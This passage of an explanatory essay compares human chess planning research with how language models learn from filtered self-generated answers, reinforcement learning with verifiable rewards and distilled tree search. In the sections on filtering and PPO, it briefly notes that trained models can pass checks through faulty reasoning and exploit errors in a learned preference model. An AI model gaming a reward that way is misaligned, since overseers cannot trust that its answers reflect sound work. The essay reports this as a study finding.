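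Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used such a model to find out which part improves with practice. Their game resembles noughts and crosses on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the winner is the first to get four in a row. The model gives a position a quick value by counting certain features and adding up their weights:

V(s) = Σ wᵢ·fᵢ(s) + noise

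The model then searches the possible moves. In one example, two moves for Black have values of 2.3 and 1.8, so the model looks at White's replies to the first, which is better for Black. These replies lead to values of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would pick the reply that is worst for Black, so the first move's value drops from 2.3 to 0.3, and the model turns to the second move. It also drops unpromising lines and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do.

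When fitted to 40 players, the model predicted 40.8 per cent of moves it had not seen, far more than chance. It also predicted, to some extent, how long the players thought and which squares they looked at. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives and found that predicting people's choices required the stored values, the search and the lapses of attention.

Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents and gained 90 ± 26 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and fewer lapses of attention for 46. The quality of the stored values declined slightly instead of improving, which lowered the players' ratings by about 7 points. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so the deeper planning did not come from taking more time.

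If practice turned calculation into better quick judgement, as in expert iteration, the stored values should have improved. They didn't improve in the laboratory, though they may have had little room to. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, the stored values started out worse than in the laboratory and improved over the first hundred games, along with planning depth and attention. So people seem to learn better values at first, and then continue to improve in other ways.

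Skilled players also reconstructed positions more accurately from memory. In Chase and Simon's experiments, this ability seemed to reflect stored chess knowledge. In this game it accompanied deeper planning, so we can't tell from good recall alone whether a player has learned better evaluations.

The evidence for deeper planning depends on the model. People may use features that it leaves out, and its estimate that they plan four to six moves ahead is higher than what they report. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the later moves are only loosely worked out. They also found the same link between skill and depth with other versions of the model. But when they gave players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, players with more time planned deeper without playing better. In the model, this is because players overlooked more features at the longest limit.

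*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes the game as relatively simple, and a hundred games are very little compared with a master's experience of chess. De Groot compared players who were all fairly strong, which may be why he found no large difference in search depth. Some later studies of chess did find that better players search deeper. Gobet's SEARCH model also predicts this, because templates suggest moves automatically and make imagined positions easier to keep in mind. Deeper planning can therefore result from stored knowledge.

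### A familiar mate hides a shorter one

Stored knowledge can also stop a player from finding a better move. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* describes experiments from 2008 in which Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet asked strong players for the quickest win in a position. The position allowed both a five-move smothered mate, which every good player knows, and a less familiar mate in three. All the players soon saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. The researchers also used a version with one piece moved so that only the mate in three worked. The table gives the share of players who found the mate in three.

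| Player | Both mates possible | Only the mate in three possible |
|---|---|---|
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average player) | Not tested | 0% |

International Masters did about as well with the familiar mate on the board as class A players did without it. Class A players are rated about 600 Elo points, or three standard deviations, lower and would normally score about 3 per cent against an International Master.

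The researchers also tracked the eye movements of other Candidate Masters. While these players believed they were looking for alternatives, their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on those of the shorter one. In the terms of AlphaZero's search, a move with a high prior was taking nearly all the visits. AlphaZero's exploration bonus would eventually have led it to try other moves, but these players never got that far. (Leela's network sometimes ranks the right move first in an earlier layer and then plays another, whereas these players seem never to have considered the shorter mate.)

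If people reuse earlier solutions, solving one problem should affect how they solve a similar one afterwards. One group of experts first saw a position with both a familiar mate and a mate in three, and failed to find the mate in three. They then saw a version in which the familiar mate no longer worked, and needed 78 seconds to find the mate in three, although they already knew the position. Experts who started with this second version needed 37 seconds. The familiar mate was still distracting the first group.

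The smothered mate would also have won a real game, so missing a faster win would not have changed the result. Bilalić and colleagues report similar effects when they asked for the best move instead of the shortest win, but players seem most likely to miss a better move when the familiar one is good enough. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices, some of them on positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices given these positions avoided the blunder, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. Calculation can apparently correct a stored move that fails, but players have little reason to keep calculating when the stored move works.

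### Fast and slow thinking

Anthony and colleagues based their account of human learning on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 is fast and automatic, and Type 2 is slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman popularized the theory under the names System 1 and System 2. According to the theory, Type 1 thinking is often correct, and Type 2 thinking can be biased. Helm, McCormick and Reyna call the version of Evans and Stanovich (2013) and Kahneman (2011) "default interventionist", because Type 1 thinking supplies an answer by default and Type 2 thinking occasionally overrides it. In a rival version, by Barbey and Sloman (2007), both types work at the same time and compete.

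A serious objection is that the properties listed for each type need not occur together. If thinking can be slow and deliberate in some respects and automatic in others, calling it Type 1 or Type 2 explains little. The players in the smothered-mate experiment searched slowly and deliberately for another solution, but something they were unaware of controlled where they looked, so their thinking had features of both types.

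Chess skill also fits poorly with the default-interventionist theory, in which a fast system answers once and a slow one may correct it. In Chase and Simon's theory, as Gobet stresses, players recognise patterns in every position they imagine and use them to choose the next move to examine. Calculation consists partly of fast recognition. AlphaZero works in much the same way, since it runs its network on every new position in the search, so it is closer to Chase and Simon's theory than to the default-interventionist theory that inspired the comparison.

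Dual-process theory also does not settle when to trust a fast judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had argued for relying on experts' intuition. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The situation must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable sign that the judgement is right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that experience leads to expertise only when feedback is prompt and accurate, which requires a predictable task.

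Chess meets these conditions well because its rules never change and a strong opponent soon punishes a mistake. But a player who gets that feedback in most positions can still lack it in rare ones, as the Go program KataGo did with rings of stones.

### How far the comparison with expert iteration goes

Human players and AlphaZero both use quick judgements to decide which moves to examine, and both use search to correct those judgements. The experiments support this part of the comparison, but they provide much less evidence about whether players' stored knowledge comes from their own calculations.

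Chase and Simon believed that chess experts do store the results of past calculation. They wrote that years of practice turn slow, conscious reasoning into fast perception. But their experiments tested what players remember, which doesn't show how they learned it, since a player can also learn a pattern from a book or a coach. The remembered patterns, called chunks, are groups of pieces, whereas AlphaZero's network learns a probability for every move. For a chunk to hold the result of a calculation, the player must have linked it to a move or a judgement, and recall tests don't measure such links. A better test would have players work out the solutions to one set of positions and show them the solutions to another. They would then have a few seconds to choose moves in new positions similar to those in both sets.

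People also improve how they search. In the four-in-a-row game, players learned to plan deeper and overlook less while their stored values hardly changed. AlphaZero's search procedure stays the same throughout training, but it searches longer lines as the network concentrates on fewer moves. Some of the human gain in depth could have a similar cause.

The largest difference between human players and AlphaZero is how much experience they need. *Expert intuition* reports that the very best performers have practised for ten years or more, or roughly 10,000 hours. A player who spent all of that time on one-hour games would play 10,000 games, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. A master who learned 50,000 chunks in 10,000 hours would have to learn five an hour, so people cannot need thousands of examples of each chunk.

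Human experts can manage with fewer games than AlphaZero partly because they can learn from books and teachers, which AlphaZero didn't have, and so don't have to discover everything themselves. Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues (2005), in *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise*, asked two large groups of tournament players how they had spent their time on chess. Serious solitary study, tournament play and formal instruction were all associated with higher playing strength.

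A teacher can also explain why a move is good. AlphaZero's visit-count targets contain no explanations, so the network has to learn from many examples which features of the board matter. If a coach says that a sacrifice works because the pawn in front of the king has to capture, the student can look for the same feature in a different position the next day.

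## How do language models learn from their own filtered answers?

AlphaZero's network learns from the search's move preferences and the results of games. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, so its training examples can also contain the steps that led to the answer. In filtered self-training, the model produces these examples itself:

1. For each problem in a training set, the model writes many answers, choosing each next word at random according to its own probabilities.
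2. A program checks the answers, for example by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running tests on computer code.
3. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, makes the model more likely to produce the answers that passed.
4. The new model writes the answers for the next round.

### A search without a tree

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model writes the complete answer y to problem x, and let r(x,y) be 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Sampling until an answer passes is the same as drawing from a new policy:

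q(y|x) = r(x,y)·p(y|x) / Σ r(x,y′)·p(y′|x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. This policy always passes the check, so its average reward is at least as high as the model's. The filter is therefore a policy improvement operator, like MCTS, and the model with its filter plays the part of the expert. But it compares only complete answers. A tree search can drop a bad line early and spend its effort elsewhere, while the filter discards an answer with one mistake in the last step as readily as nonsense.

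The filter also needs a way to check answers. MCTS can improve the choice of move in any Go position, including during a real game, but filtering can improve the answer to a new mathematics problem only if a checker is available. Usually none is, so the model answers new problems without the expert.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer among 32 is 1 − (1 − p)³².

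| Chance that one answer is correct | Correct answers expected in 32 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | Nearly 1 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Repeating the last row for ten rounds without any training would raise the chance of a usable answer only to 0.27. Training on easier problems can help more. If it raises the success rate on the hard problem from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance in the next round rises from 0.03 to 0.28.

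### Why a round should help

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derive the loop from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates two steps. The aim is to find network weights θ that maximise the log-probability of a correct answer,

log Σ r(x,y)·p_θ(y|x)

This is hard to do directly because the sum covers every possible text. But the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so for any distribution q over correct answers,

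log Σ r(x,y)·p_θ(y|x) ≥ Σ q(y)·log(p_θ(y|x)/q(y))

The expectation step keeps θ fixed and picks the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. That turns out to be the filtered policy above, for which the two sides are equal. The maximisation step keeps q fixed and changes θ to increase

Σ q(y)·log p_θ(y|x)

which is what ordinary fine-tuning on the kept answers does. The right-hand side goes up, and since the left-hand side can't be smaller, the probability of a correct answer goes up too.

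Suppose the model writes correct solution A with probability 0.04, correct solution B with probability 0.01, and something wrong otherwise. Filtering out the wrong answers raises A to 0.8 and B to 0.2. A remains four times as likely as B, and a solution with probability zero stays at zero. Before fine-tuning, the log-probability that the model writes a correct solution is log 0.05, or about −3.0. If fine-tuning quadruples the probability of each correct solution, this rises to log 0.2, or about −1.6.

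The guarantee covers only the training problems and assumes an exact value of q, which in practice is estimated from a few dozen samples. Singh and colleagues saw accuracy on new programming problems fall in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, probably because the model was overfitting to the training set, which had only 2,342 problems.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

REINFORCE and other policy gradient methods raise the average reward directly. Its slope is

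∇ Σ r(x,y)·p_θ(y|x) = Σ p_θ(y|x)·r(x,y)·∇log p_θ(y|x)

because the slope of p is p times the slope of log p. To estimate the right-hand side, a program samples answers from the model and averages r·∇log p. A wrong answer contributes nothing, and a correct one contributes exactly the slope that fine-tuning on it would use. The first small step of fine-tuning on filtered answers is therefore a policy gradient step, as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, noted about their own version of the loop.

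After that step, an online method soon samples new answers from the updated model, while filtered self-training keeps using the old ones until the round ends. Online methods also usually make wrong answers less likely. If the program first subtracts the average reward of 0.05 from each answer's reward, a correct answer gets a weight of 0.95 and a wrong one gets −0.05. This subtraction leaves the average slope the same but makes the estimate less noisy.

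Both methods give easy problems more weight. With 32 samples per problem, a problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time supplies about 29 training examples, compared with 1.6 from one it solves 5 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten answers per problem, which would reduce the ratio between these two problems from about 18 to 6.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

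A filter that checks only the final answer also keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a question has five options, and the model reasons soundly to the right one 5 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses at random. It is then correct 5 + 0.2 × 95 = 24 per cent of the time, and only about a fifth of the answers that pass the filter contain sound reasoning, however many samples are drawn.

Zelikman and colleagues found this problem in CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life. Some of the reasoning that passed the filter merely asserted that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it. Sampling more randomly made the problem worse. In arithmetic, it made the model's written steps for addition nonsensical, and learning stalled. The loop still seems to have improved the reasoning overall. For questions that the model got right both before and after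 training, 20 crowdworkers were 30 per cent more likely to rank the later reasoning above the earlier.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) object in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* that a learner's errors limit the quality of the data it generates. A stricter check removes more of these errors. A program written by guesswork rarely passes a full set of tests, and a computer checks every step of a formal proof.

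### Proofs, hints and word problems

Formal theorem proving was among the first uses of expert iteration with language models. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify them. Their expert still used tree search, extending up to 512 partial proofs per attempt and sampling eight next steps for each. It used the model's estimate of the remaining proof length to decide which partial proof to extend first. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the proofs it had found.

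Over eight rounds of expert iteration, the share of new library theorems that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3 to 62.6 per cent. With the same total computation, expert iteration outperformed a longer search with the original model. The researchers also generated 5,600 inequalities at several levels of difficulty, without proofs. Expert iteration eventually proved six at the hardest level, while repeated search without training proved none. The model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps, so it still could not solve most olympiad problems.

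STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applied the loop to reasoning in ordinary language. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and started from a handful of worked examples. The model wrote only one answer per question, so it would have learned nothing from the questions it got wrong. For those questions, the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided.

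| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Hints helped most with arithmetic addition. Without them, the model learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add shorter ones. With them, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1 per cent to 32 per cent in one round. In GSM8K, hints supplied only 0.5 per cent of the training problems and made little difference. Singh and colleagues dropped hints because, in early trials, they led to many more solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

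Gulcehre and colleagues introduced ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) in 2023. Its "Grow" step samples a large set of outputs, and its "Improve" step trains on the best. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) reports that ReST improved machine translation considerably. Because translation quality is a matter of degree, ReST scores each output and reuses the same samples for several Improve steps, raising the score threshold each time. Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind simplified this to a single pass-or-fail check and retrained the original model each round instead of continuing from the previous round's model. Restarting from the original model made little difference on the training task but gave much better results on other programming problems.

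They applied their version to PaLM 2 models and the 7,500 competition problems of the MATH training set. The model found at least one correct solution for about 5,000 of them. After three rounds, the larger model solved 41.9 per cent of new problems, compared with 40.3 per cent after a single round with three times as many samples. We would expect this small difference if later rounds benefit from a better model, but the researchers ran the experiment only once. Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human solutions, even when both sets covered the same problems with one solution each.

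### Expert iteration against PPO

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an online policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the model. Havrilla, Du and colleagues compared it with filtered self-training, which they call expert iteration, on two sizes of Llama 2 in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Both methods started with models trained on human solutions to GSM8K problems. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in 96 attempts.

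| | 7 billion parameters, one attempt | Any of 96 | 13 billion parameters, one attempt | Any of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41% | 72% | 48% | 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 80% | 53% | 88% |
| PPO | 44% | 77% | 51% | 85% |

When training started without human solutions, PPO scored about one percentage point higher than expert iteration on GSM8K. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, expert iteration scored higher, with 58 per cent to PPO's 44 in one case and 69 to 51 in another. PPO needed about a tenth as many samples in the main comparison, though both methods took around a day. With 4 samples per problem instead of 96, expert iteration needed no more samples than PPO, and its final score was a few points lower.

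Part of the gain in the "any of 96" column comes from a low starting score. With half as much training on human solutions, the smaller model would have scored 76 per cent instead of 72, so expert iteration would have added only 4 points. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that neither method explored much beyond solutions the models could already produce.

Expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds, although the expert, which makes many attempts at each problem, still had a large lead over a single attempt. The smaller model solved 48 per cent of new problems in one attempt and 80 per cent in 96. Training seems to have stopped carrying that lead over to new problems.

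### Beside online reinforcement learning

By 2025, online reinforcement learning with such automatic checks, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), was the main method behind the strongest reasoning models. Filtered fine-tuning remains attractive when the check is reliable and online training would be too expensive, because developers can collect all the answers first and then run an ordinary training job. It is riskier when the answers are judged by a learned model of human preferences. Havrilla and colleagues note that PPO has done better in that setting, probably because it penalises straying from the initial model, while expert iteration has nothing to stop it from exploiting errors in the preference model.

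Training on filtered answers can also transfer skill from a large model to a small one. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 model did better when trained on the larger one's solutions than on its own. Developers can then add online training, as with DeepCoder-14B, a programming model that first imitated the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and then learned by reinforcement learning.

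*ReST-RL* (2025) combines the methods more closely. It uses rewards to select promising beginnings of solutions, then uses online reinforcement learning to train the model to finish them, instead of training it to imitate the old endings. On several programming benchmarks, this beat both online training alone and an offline method related to ReST.

### New abilities or better odds?

If filtering only reweights answers that the model already gives, training might make the model more reliable without teaching it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that this is true of current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They studied online methods, not filtered fine-tuning, but the argument applies to both. They compared trained models with their base models using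 pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

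A test with two problems shows how the pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. Training raises the first rate to 80 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 16 to 40 per cent, but the trained model's average pass@k can never exceed 50 per cent, and the base model overtakes it at seven attempts.

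Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, however, beat its base model at every k. The researchers concluded that imitating a teacher can add new ways of reasoning, but current RLVR cannot.

One reply is that base models may reach some correct answers by guessing. Answers in the AIME, a contest used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is correct too. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. However, Yue and colleagues had checked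 reasoning by hand and found a sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved. Guessing can't easily explain their programming results either, so the reply weakens the evidence from mathematics more than the general claim.

Another reply comes from tracking individual problems during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although losses on other problems increasingly cancelled these gains. Some apparent gains could be luck. Even without training, a model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent on a problem has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23 per cent chance of solving it at least once in the next 256. In a second, more convincing experiment, which restricted updates to the hardest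 group of training problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. The chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes 30 steps about once in 44,000 attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 24. Training that produces this improvement teaches the model no new kind of step, but lets it solve problems that were practically out of reach. The inequalities that Polu and colleagues' model proved only after training may be an example.

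Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call this a new ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that training mostly sharpens what the model already does well and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its competence. That seems right, but it leaves open how far repeated rounds can extend that limit. The evidence for filtered fine-tuning is more favourable than the evidence for the models Yue and colleagues tested. Singh and colleagues found higher pass@k at every k they measured, and in the work on Lean proofs, the share of competition problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 41.2 to 47.3 per cent.

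### What the filter loses

In theory, the filter preserves the relative frequencies of correct solutions, but a finite sample can miss rare ones. A correct approach that makes up 1 per cent of a model's answers has a 72 per cent chance of not appearing in 32 samples. When it doesn't appear, training on the other correct answers makes it rarer still. Similarly, a Go move that the search never visits becomes less likely after training.

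*Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that answers became more alike in both wording and meaning over successive rounds of self-improvement, with all three training methods it tested. Correct answers became more alike too, so the loss of variety was not just the harmless kind that comes from making fewer different mistakes. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that simply fine-tuning a small model for longer had a similar effect, until the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning per problem.

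A model's answers can become less diverse even when their wording stays varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) estimated how many really different answers a model gives to the same prompt. Over several stages of training, the average fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and 16 samples on GSM8K contained the equivalent of only 1.3 different answers. A measure based on word choice stayed level or rose. How fast diversity falls also depends on the model. In *Break Step* (2026), small models repeatedly learned from the better half of their own texts, chosen for quality instead of correctness, and some lost variety in vocabulary much faster than others.

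Some comparisons show no loss in pass@k. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1 after reinforcement learning. This does not contradict Yue and colleagues, whose curves usually crossed at larger k. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared GRPO, a common online method, with two kinds of fine-tuning on a model's own answers. GRPO narrowed the range of answers and both kinds of fine-tuning widened it, yet pass@8 and pass@32 did not differ detectably. A drop in pass@k can also come from very few problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after reinforcement learning, a difference of one problem in a set of 30.

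For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the base model could solve and the trained model cannot. The base model often solved these problems only occasionally, which is where repeated attempts or a search can help most. If training removes the rare correct answers, a later search has fewer of them to find, even when the model's first answers improve.

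## Can tree search be distilled into a language model?

Filtered self-training discards a rejected answer entirely, but a tree search over reasoning steps could keep the sound steps at the beginning and try other ways to continue. Several groups have tried to train language models on such searches, much as AlphaZero's network was trained, with mixed results.

### Why text is harder to search than a board

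A Go program searches over moves, with at most 362 to choose from, counting a pass. A language model writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, but a single token is rarely a step in an argument, so programs search over longer pieces of text. *DeepSearch* (2025), which runs MCTS during training, uses steps of 256 tokens and allows answers of up to 16,384 tokens, so the tree can be 64 steps deep. *DeepSearch* tested step lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens and found that longer steps made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find.

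With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1,280 possible steps of 256 tokens, compared with a naive estimate of about 10^767 lines of play for a whole game of Go. Nearly all of these steps are gibberish, so the search considers only the few that the model proposes. Running more simulations doesn't help if none of those is good.

A board game also has exact rules, which let a program reject illegal moves, work out the next position and recognise a win. A program can add a sentence to an argument just as easily, but no simple rule determines whether the sentence follows from the ones before it. When the model uses tools, for example to search the web, the program may have to carry out a step to find its result.

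It is also hard to judge a partial solution. The obvious measure is how often the model reaches the right answer from that point, which a program can estimate by sampling continuations. If the true rate is 50 per cent, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Sampling 16 continuations for each of four candidates at each of 64 steps would take 4,096 continuations for a single problem. A value network would take much less computation to run, but it has to learn from these noisy estimates.

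### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

The AI company DeepSeek ran into these problems while developing its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers prompted a language model to mark the steps of its answers, then ran MCTS over those steps, guided by a value model. They trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process, which is a form of expert iteration.

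DeepSeek-R1's developers tried to improve a language model with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), but the attempt failed. They limited how far the search could extend each node because there were too many possible steps to explore, but this could leave the search stuck with mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step, so its errors directly affected the answers, and the developers found it hard to train one accurate enough for the language model to keep improving. They concluded that MCTS can help a model answer questions if a good value model already exists, but that improving a model through repeated search remains a major challenge. They added that their failure doesn't show the approach cannot work. They reported no scores for the attempt, so we can't tell whether the number of possible steps or the value model was the bigger problem.

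DeepSeek instead used GRPO, which samples a group of complete answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. Rewarded only for correct answers and the required format, the model went from solving 15.6 per cent of AIME problems in one attempt to solving 77.9 per cent.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had more success with tree search. It used 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers and small language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The model writes each step as a comment and Python code that carries it out, and the search keeps the step only if the code runs. This catches some errors, but code can run and still calculate the wrong thing.

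They also made the value model's task easier. Suppose that eight simulations pass through each of three candidate steps, and that six, five and none of them reach the right answer. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, the steps have average values of 0.5, 0.25 and −1. The first two differ by a single simulation, which may be luck, but the third is clearly worse. Guan and colleagues therefore did not train their scoring model to predict these values. They paired the best candidates with the worst and trained it to score the better one higher, with the loss

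−log σ(score of better step − score of worse step)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss is small when the better step has a much higher score.

A 7-billion-parameter model initially scored 58.8 per cent on the MATH benchmark. After four rounds of search and training, it scored 89.4 per cent with 8 search trajectories per problem and 90.0 per cent with 64. Both later scores used search, so they don't show how much of the improvement the language model would keep without it.

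A formal proof language gives tree search exact rules, as a board game does. In Lean, each proof step either fails or leaves a definite list of statements still to prove, although the value of an unfinished proof remains uncertain. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean proofs.

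Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and used reinforcement learning to train the system to prove them. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have earned a silver medal. As with rStar-Math, the whole system produced this result, not the network alone. Nature Asia also says the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

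DeepSeek could check final answers too, so this ability alone can't explain why the other two projects succeeded. It probably helped that those two could also check individual steps, at least partly, and that Guan and colleagues did not need precise values. But the three projects used different models, data and amounts of computation, and nobody has compared the methods under equal conditions.

### The choice, the preferences or the record

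A language model can be trained to imitate a finished search's final choice, its preferences among moves, or a written record of the search. In the noughts-and-crosses trap from the beginning, the final choice is an edge move, and the preferences are the share of visits each move received. The written record might read: "Try the corner. Crosses block and threaten two lines at once, so the corner loses. Try an edge. Both sides keep blocking until the board is full. Play the edge."

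AlphaZero's network learns the search's preferences among moves. In rStar-Math, the language model learns from solutions that the search selected, and the scoring model learns from preferences between steps. Unlike preferences or selected solutions, a written record of the search includes the reasons for a choice.

In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues trained a language model on searches written out as text, including wrong turns and backtracking, for a game where the player combines numbers to reach a target. The model solved more problems than one trained only on correct solutions. Lehnert and colleagues (2024) trained their Searchformer to write out the steps of the A* algorithm before giving a plan for a maze or Sokoban level. They then had it generate many of these written searches and trained it further on the shorter ones that still led to an optimal plan. After this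 training, it needed fewer steps than the A* searches it had first imitated.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz et al., 2025) compares two ways of using search. In external planning, a separate program runs MCTS and the language model supplies moves, positions and values. In internal planning, the model itself writes out a tree of possible continuations and then chooses a move. Both made the model play better. Board games suit internal planning because a model can learn the rules well enough to write down the next position correctly, whereas the consequences of a step in an open-ended task are harder to predict.

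### From board games to mathematics

Molfetta and colleagues used records of game searches to train language models for other tasks. They trained a small MuZero-style program on each of four games: Connect Four, a simplified Othello, the domino-placing game Domineering, and a version of noughts and crosses with movable pieces. Each program then played itself from varied openings, with 50 simulations per move. The researchers turned these searches into about 15,600 training examples, a fifth of which were simple questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

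For the rest, the researchers converted each search into a short text that names the chosen move, at most one alternative (the most visited) and at most one reply by the opponent. A program replays these moves to check that the text describes them correctly. The visit counts and values help determine the text's content but do not appear in it. In one Connect Four example, the text ranks column 4 above column 7 and states that the game continues after a reply in column 1. It gives no reason why column 4 is better, so it preserves very little of the search.

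The researchers first fine-tuned models directly on these texts. The average score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 30.3, but its share of legal moves in new games fell from 65 to 35 per cent. In their better method, the model sees only the board and writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the model, which also sees the record, gives probabilities for each next token of that answer, and training moves the first model's probabilities towards them. Like DAgger, this trains the model on situations that result from its own choices. Qwen3-4B-Base then averaged 36.6 on the mathematics benchmarks, and its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15 to 45 per cent.

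### How much of the gain comes from the search?

For comparison, Molfetta and colleagues used the same method to train the same models on games played by a simple program that follows fixed rules and does no search. The training texts from these games give only the move and a fact about it, such as that it completes a line of four. The table shows each model's gain over its untrained version, in percentage points.

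| Model | Mathematics, rule-based player | Mathematics, search | Wins, rule-based player | Wins, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +9.8 | +12.5 | +20.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning off | +2.7 | +3.1 | 0.0 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning on | 0.0 | +0.1 | +2.1 | +9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | −0.3 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the rule-based player accounts for 78 per cent of the gain in mathematics and two-thirds of the gain in wins. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on search. The student may have picked up general reasoning habits from the frozen copy, which had written reasoning switched on while the student had it off. All the examples also end with a boxed answer, as the mathematics tests require. This may help a base model more than models that have already learned to follow instructions.

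The remaining 2.7 points in mathematics are weak evidence that search helps. In a separate set of runs on the search records, lowering the learning rate raised the average by 2.6 points, and the other three models show almost no difference between the two kinds of record. Adding game variants with changed rules also raised the mathematics score by 2.6 points, from 36.6 to 39.2, so variety may matter as much as search.

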